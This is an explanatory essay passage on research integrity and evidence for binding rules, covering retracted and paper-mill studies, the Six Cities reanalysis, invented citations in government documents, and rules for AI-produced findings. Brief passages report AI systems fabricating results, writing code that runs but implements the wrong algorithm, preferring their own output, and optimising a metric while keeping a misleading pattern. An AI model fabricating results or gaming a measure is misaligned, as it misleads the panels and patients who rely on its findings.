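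Retraction is supposed to deal with such trials. Xu and colleagues removed retracted trials from the meta-analyses that had used them. According to the commentary *Beyond retractions*, the pooled effect changed direction in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, and statistical significance changed in 16%. Reviews distorted in this way had contributed to 157 clinical guidelines. Citations of retracted papers fall by only 6.9% a year, and at that rate they take about ten years to halve.

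Contamination is still rare across medicine as a whole. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* (2025) matched the references of life-science reviews against a database of retractions. An earlier version of that study found that 179 of 100,000 reviews cited articles retracted as paper mill products. But this method detects only retracted papers, and many paper mill articles are never retracted. In Live Science's *Fake studies are slowing lifesaving medical research*, researchers who study fraud report that 97% of the 712 problematic genetics papers they had identified remained uncorrected.

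Reviewers who look for fabrication themselves can find far more of it. A team reviewing animal studies of brain haemorrhage checked the images in every paper and found problems in 243 of 608 (40%), according to *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*. That rate can't be assumed to apply to clinical trials, because it comes from one field of animal research and image problems can be honest mistakes.

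Panels can also miss retractions because of timing. The 2026 cholesterol guideline came out more than a year after its committee searched the literature. A panel on that schedule will miss any retraction in between unless someone checks again, and after publication there may be nobody responsible for checking for new retractions.

*Does identification of misconduct in studies affect medical guidelines* quotes a study by Avenell and colleagues, who examined 68 reviews, guidelines and trials that cited a group of trial reports affected by misconduct. They judged that 13 of the guidelines and reviews would probably reach different findings without those reports. By 2018, only one of the 68 seemed to have been reassessed by its authors.

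Panels also rely on other people's reference lists, and some of those references don't exist. Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited medical papers and found at least one fabricated reference in about 1 in 2,828 papers from 2023 and 1 in 277 from the first weeks of 2026, according to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. Government reports have also contained fabricated references. This problem is the easiest of these to fix, because software can check whether a reference exists.

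Some reviewers have tightened their rules. Live Science reports that Cochrane, a large producer of systematic reviews, has a policy of excluding suspect studies. The GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From* (2026) advises reviewers to be wary of formulaic titles, implausibly large effects, missing pre-registration and a lack of correction for multiple tests. Plenty of honest papers have one or two of these features, so they are better reasons to examine a paper closely than to exclude it. None of them would expose a careful forgery, because detecting one usually requires access to the data.

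### The Six Cities reanalysis

A reanalysis of the original data overturned a finding from Duke, while a reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities study upheld a finding with much larger economic consequences.

Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that, after adjustment for smoking and other risk factors, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville in Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage in Wisconsin (95% confidence interval 8% to 47%). The link was strongest for fine particles, which averaged about 30 micrograms per cubic metre in Steubenville and 11 in Portage. In 1995 researchers found a similar but weaker association in American Cancer Society data covering many more cities.

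The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on both studies in 1997 when it set the first national limits on fine particles, including an annual average of 15 micrograms. Industry groups expected enormous costs. They also raised a reasonable scientific objection that six cities provide only six levels of pollution to compare, and that Steubenville and Portage differ in many ways besides pollution. Critics in industry and Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard declined to publish them because the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

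Harvard instead gave access to outside researchers chosen by the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry fund jointly. The team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, also reanalysed the Cancer Society study. It checked a sample of the records against the original questionnaires and death certificates, then reran the published analysis. It found a programming error that had cut short the follow-up of some participants. Its estimate of the difference between Steubenville and Portage was 28%, compared with the published 26%.

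The team then tested whether the association held up under different statistical models and after adjustment for other possible explanations, such as income, climate and other pollutants. In July 2000 it reported that the association had held up. But it was stronger among people with less education, and in the Cancer Society data it weakened after adjustment for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant.

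The reanalysis made fraud, serious coding errors and a lucky choice of model very unlikely explanations. It couldn't rule out chance or unmeasured confounding, because it used the same people. The Cancer Society study was better evidence against chance, since it had different participants in many more places. A stronger test of confounding came in 2006, when Harvard researchers reported that death rates in the six cities had fallen more where fine-particle pollution had fallen more. A fixed difference between the cities can't easily explain that pattern. The EPA lowered the annual limit to 12 micrograms in 2012.

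### Should the data have to be public?

Demands for the data continued after the reanalysis. Members of Congress repeatedly introduced bills to stop the EPA from using studies whose data weren't public, but none became law. In January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule that gave such studies less weight, and a federal court cancelled it the following month. An executive order of May 2025 revived the issue by requiring federal agencies to follow "gold standard science". The standard has nine requirements, including that science be reproducible, transparent and open about error. On her blog, deevybee, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop calls the order a clever move because it is hard to oppose without seeming to oppose high standards.

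Supporters of public data argue persuasively that people who must obey a costly rule should be able to check the evidence for it, since a journal's reviewers rarely see the data. *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools* (Lumbard and Routledge, 2025) makes a related case for medical journals, calling open data a frontline defence against misconduct. Baggerly and Coombes could expose the flaws in the Duke signatures only because some of the data were online.

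But health records are hard to make anonymous. Someone who knows a participant's city, age and date of death could often identify them. A strict rule would also exclude older studies whose participants never agreed to have their data published, however well those studies had held up when checked. The Six Cities study would have counted for less than an NHANES paper that anyone could quickly reproduce, even though Krewski's team had examined it far more closely than almost any reviewer examines an NHANES paper.

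NHANES shows that public data can lead to errors as well as help expose them. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, accept that openness protects against misconduct but argue that freely available data need safeguards. Spick and colleagues favour controlled access, with researchers registering their analyses in advance. Registration would also give reviewers an approximate count of the tests behind each published result, which they now lack.

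For a binding rule, letting a competent, independent team examine the data matters more than letting everyone examine it. The Six Cities arrangement gave such a team access without breaking the promise to participants. It also took years and needed a funder that both sides would accept, so it is practical only for the few findings that a rule relies on heavily.

Controlled access is easier to apply widely, but it has to cover all the data researchers can mine. UK Biobank makes researchers apply for access, yet the number of papers using its data more than doubled between 2022 and 2025. According to Spick and colleagues, the mass-produced papers typically used genetic summary data that anyone can download.

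## Findings produced by AI systems: what is checked now and what is proposed

Researchers probably used AI for some of the work on the mass-produced papers on public health data. AI systems can now run a whole study, from hypothesis to manuscript. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that wrote complete papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. A reviewer who spent eight hours checking each of those 100 papers would need 20 working weeks.

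### How good AI systems are at research

AI does best when a test can show whether an attempt worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced the faults, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

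AI is much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 70%, so the model may have done little better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

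For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and did poorly at identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for plans to use AI to check AI output.

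Kong and colleagues' survey, which covers work up to June 2026, similarly describes AI as strong on structured tasks with an external check and weak on open-ended ones. AI-written code can run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm, and even leading models sometimes fabricate results.

In a search for risk factors, agents are probably already good at raising the AUC, because it is easy to measure. It takes judgement to notice that outcome labels are wrong or that a pattern is misleading. For example, an agent told to maximise the AUC would keep the misleading asthma pattern in the pneumonia data.

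### Why proofs are different

Mathematicians can trust a computer-checked proof whether a person or an AI system wrote it, and no matter how many failed attempts came first. A program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language for writing such proofs.

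Heidari and Mohseni (2026) explain in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that a formal proof check establishes that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. Someone still has to confirm that the statement means what the mathematicians intended, but that is usually much less work than checking the proof.

A risk factor has no such checker, because it is a claim about people, and no chain of logic can establish what happened to them. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, makes the same point about all science outside mathematics. Software can still check parts of the claim:

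| Claim | What would check it |
|---|---|
| The cited study exists | Software, in seconds |
| The code and data give the reported AUC | Software, if the authors released both |
| The data record what really happened | A person comparing a sample with the original records |
| The score works for other people | A test on new people |
| Changing the factor would help | Usually a randomised trial |

AI could reduce the work of the first two checks to almost nothing, and could help with the third. It can't do much to speed up the last two, because a study of ten-year outcomes still takes ten years unless someone has already collected the data.

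### Invented references in official documents

Several governments have published documents with invented references, even though it is easy to check that a reference exists. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, counts five cases in which AI-generated text or citations embarrassed a government.

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy, which the government published for comment on April 10, 2026. The news outlet News24 then found that several of the academic journals the draft cited were fictitious, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on April 26. He said the most plausible explanation was that staff had included AI-generated citations without checking them, and promised consequences for those responsible, according to SAnews' *Minister announces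 withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Schutters' *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026) reports that a replacement should be ready by March 2027.

The US health department has had two such cases. In May 2025, a commission led by its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. The report cited studies that didn't seem to exist and misinterpreted others, according to Techdirt's *RFK Jr.’s MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Seem To Exist* (2025). The White House blamed formatting problems and said they didn't undermine the report's substance.

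The second case concerned grants that Congress funds to prevent teenage pregnancy. Three-quarters of the money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. In June 2026 the department issued new conditions, including that grantees teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued. According to a declaration in the case, five of the seven articles the department cited could not be found as cited. Two seemed to be invented, and the other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals. In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a federal judge in Washington called such references a hallmark of AI-generated citations and blocked the new policy while the case continues. The judge did not reinstate the grants the department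 had already terminated.

The fake sources were a small part of the ruling reported in *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026), although the headline mentions them. The judge also found that the conditions were probably too vague, that the department had not explained its change of policy, and that requiring abstinence education went against the evidence. The department had apparently dropped the expert review it once used to identify proven programmes. The policy would probably have been blocked even if all seven articles had been real, because the court had seen no evidence of any pregnancy prevention programme centred on body literacy.

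Checking that citations are real therefore does not establish whether a finding is true. An invented reference shows that nobody read the source, but the claim it supports may still be true. The Duke gene signatures were false findings published in real papers in leading journals, and a reference checker would have passed them all.

Software that removes invented references could make careless work harder to spot, because a document whose authors had read none of its sources would look as sound as any other. Heidari and Mohseni suggest that authors mark which references they have read and understood and which they have only consulted. Authors could lie about this, but a reviewer can question them about a paper they say they have read.

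### Which rules bind

Several bodies have written rules for evidence produced with AI. The FDA's are the most detailed. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company would work through seven steps:

1. State the question.
2. Define the model's role in answering it.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to test the model.
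5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for that role.

The risk of using a model depends on how heavily the decision relies on it and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model predicts which patients are at low enough risk to go home instead of staying in hospital for monitoring. The risk of using the model is high because the decision is based only on its prediction and a mistake could kill someone. The guidance doesn't cover AI used to discover drugs, so a company doesn't have to account for the search that led to its product.

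Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments to fund. In a 2024 position statement, NICE said it expects companies that submit evidence to use AI only where it adds clear value, to declare its use and to keep people involved. Under a 2025 joint statement from Cochrane and three partner organisations, people who conduct systematic reviews remain responsible for the whole review and must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as which studies to include.

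The fourth version of the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (October 2026) makes researchers accountable for whatever AI helps them produce and calls for disclosure, but it explicitly creates no separate standard for AI-assisted research.

The US order on "gold standard science" has more legal force but isn't specifically about AI. President Trump signed it on May 23, 2025, the day after the children's health report came out. Each agency head must choose a senior appointee to handle alleged violations, and that appointee can have scientific information corrected. Critics fear that political appointees will use this power to discard research they dislike. Supporters can reply that someone has to enforce the standard, but an independent reviewer would do that more credibly.

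| Rule | What it covers | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | AI evidence about drugs | No, but the FDA can reject evidence it doesn't trust |
| NICE statement | Evidence that companies submit to NICE | No, but ignoring it could weaken a company's case |
| Cochrane joint statement | Systematic reviews | Only through the organisations' own editorial decisions |
| EU living guidelines | Research that uses generative AI | No |
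| "Gold standard science" order | Science that US agencies conduct or use | Agencies must follow it, but it gives outsiders no right to sue |
| Administrative Procedure Act | Decisions by US agencies | Yes, and courts can cancel decisions that break it |

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which stopped the new grant conditions, requires agencies to act reasonably and explain their reasons, whether or not they used AI. But it doesn't apply to private bodies such as the American Heart Association. If a committee there adopted a risk factor found by an AI agent, none of these rules would require it to ask how many other factors the agent had tried. There is a similar gap in US banking, where regulators' guidance on models leaves out generative and agentic AI.

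### Judging the evidence and ignoring its source

One proposal is to hold AI findings to the same tests as any others. If a score is fixed before testing and predicts well in new samples, it doesn't matter who built it, and a randomised trial is no weaker because software suggested the drug. The EU guidelines broadly take this approach, as did the judge in the grants case, who faulted the department mainly for lacking evidence and reasons.

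Equal treatment also gives researchers less reason to hide their use of AI. Heidari and Mohseni point out that nobody can see whether a researcher formed an interpretation before asking an AI system for one. They expect blanket bans to lead researchers to use AI secretly.

The main objection is that the strength of evidence can depend on how someone found it. A result that is impressive from a single test may be a fluke if an agent tried 10,000 factors, and a paper reporting the result could look exactly the same in either case.

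Supporters can answer that the number of tests is part of the evidence, and that people with fast software have the same problem. Panels would then need every team to submit a record of its search. AI may make this easier, because software can log every test an agent runs, while people rarely write down each idea they drop. But a team could run the search several times and submit only the log it liked, so someone outside the team would have to hold the records.

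### Asking more of AI findings

Equal standards may not be enough if panels can't apply them to everything they receive. Ma argues that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter, and that AI has removed much of that effort without making papers correspondingly easier to check. For example, a panel that can examine 100 findings a year could check them all if it received 80, but would leave 700 unchecked if it received 800, even if their average quality were the same.

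Ma doubts that better AI will solve this on its own. Paper mills can keep using cheap, unreliable systems, and automated checkers still miss many of the significant errors in manuscripts.

AI findings may also share errors. Suppose analysts make a certain coding mistake 10% of the time. Two independent analysts will both make it 1% of the time. But if two teams use the same AI model, and the second run repeats the first run's mistake half the time, both will make it 5% of the time, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent analysts. Reviewers may share the errors too. Ma cites a report that AI generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference, so the same model could write a paper and then approve it.

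One remedy is to make the producers do more of the checking. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. For a heart-risk score, the diagram might link the claim that the score works for women to a particular validation study and to the assumption that hospitals recorded heart attacks consistently. A reviewer could then check those links without reconstructing the whole argument. A panel could go further and require a second team to repeat the analysis with a different model.

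It is hard to decide which findings count as AI findings, because so many researchers use AI for some part of their work. Heidari and Mohseni disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, drafted parts of their paper and suggested the wording of its central test, although the main thesis was Heidari's. A stricter standard for AI findings would fall mainly on researchers who disclose their use of AI this honestly. An AI system could also produce a tidy blueprint for a false finding, and the diagram can't show whether the data are right.

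The extra requirements would be more practical if they depended on the size of the search or the number of submissions. A team that tested 10,000 factors would then face the same requirements whether it used an AI agent or students. Heidari and Mohseni also expect that journals will have to limit how many papers each author may submit.

### Requiring people to understand a finding

Heidari and Mohseni argue that people should understand research findings even if AI is more accurate and less biased than human researchers. They say a society that can't explain its findings can't recognise when those findings fail or decide together how to use them. They want the research community to be able to explain a claim, challenge it and carry on the work without the AI system.

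This argument is especially strong for binding rules. A prisoner who loses credits because of a score should be able to dispute the score, and that is very hard if nobody can explain it.

People already depend on things they don't understand. Most doctors, for example, couldn't derive the PREVENT equations. But Heidari and Mohseni argue that other people do understand such things, and anyone can question those people and hold them to account. Nobody can be questioned in this way about a finding that only an AI system understands.

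The more serious objection is that waiting for an explanation can harm patients. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still prescribe lithium on the same basis. Withholding these treatments until someone could explain them would have caused enormous suffering.

Heidari and Mohseni accept this, so their proposal would allow the use of findings that nobody understands yet. A treatment that works in trials, for example, could be used with a label saying that it is verified but not yet understood. Anyone who later relied on it in an argument would have to state this too. Researchers would then try to explain the most important findings first, including those that many other findings depend on and those whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse.

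People can also be wrong when they think they understand the biology. Doctors had plausible explanations for why suppressing extra heartbeats would help patients and why hormones would protect women's hearts, and these explanations made harmful treatments easier to accept. An explanation from an AI system could mislead a committee in the same way, particularly if it is well written. So a requirement to understand the biology can't replace a trial.

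Officials could instead be required to understand the evidence for a rule, including which people the data covered, how many factors the search tried and what result would show that the rule is wrong. They could learn all of this even when a finding comes from a neural network whose inner workings nobody can explain. This requirement wouldn't satisfy Heidari and Mohseni, who want people to know why a finding holds, but it would let someone contest the rule.

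### Provisional rules with an expiry date

These checks take time, and delay can also harm people. The Sentencing Commission had evidence against status points in 2005 but kept them in full until 2023. A provisional rule would take effect after a quicker check and lapse on a fixed date unless someone showed that it worked. The expiry date would shift the burden of proof to the rule's supporters, since most rules stay in force until critics build a case against them.

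Whether to act early depends on how likely the finding is to be true. Suppose a rule would save 100 lives a year if the finding is right and cause 50 deaths a year if it is wrong. Acting at once is better than waiting if the chance that the finding is right is above one in three. A finding fresh from a mass search might have a 14% chance, as in the earlier example of 10,000 factors, and acting on it would cause a net average of 29 deaths a year. After one independent replication the chance rises to 72%, and acting would save a net average of 58 lives a year. Even a provisional rule should therefore usually wait for a replication.

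Heidari and Mohseni would similarly allow scientists in an emergency to leave a whole investigation to AI and try to understand the result later. They would require exceptional stakes, a democratic decision and public disclosure of the shortcut, and explaining the result would become a priority.

The main objection to provisional rules is that they tend to become permanent. The federal prison risk tool is still in use even though its yearly reviews have lapsed. An automatic expiry date would have put more pressure on the Justice Department to publish the next review. But expiry could also have left prisons without a score for deciding who earns extra credits, so lawmakers would have to decide in advance what replaces an expired rule.

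Some harm, such as a year in prison, also can't be undone when a rule expires. Provisional rules are therefore safer where the authority can compensate people for their effects or reverse them, as the transplant network could by giving patients back their waiting time.

If every hospital adopts a provisional rule at once, researchers also lose the evidence needed to judge it, because they have no untreated patients for comparison. Authorities could avoid this by introducing the rule place by place in random order, as Virginia could have done with its risk score, and comparing results before the rule expires.
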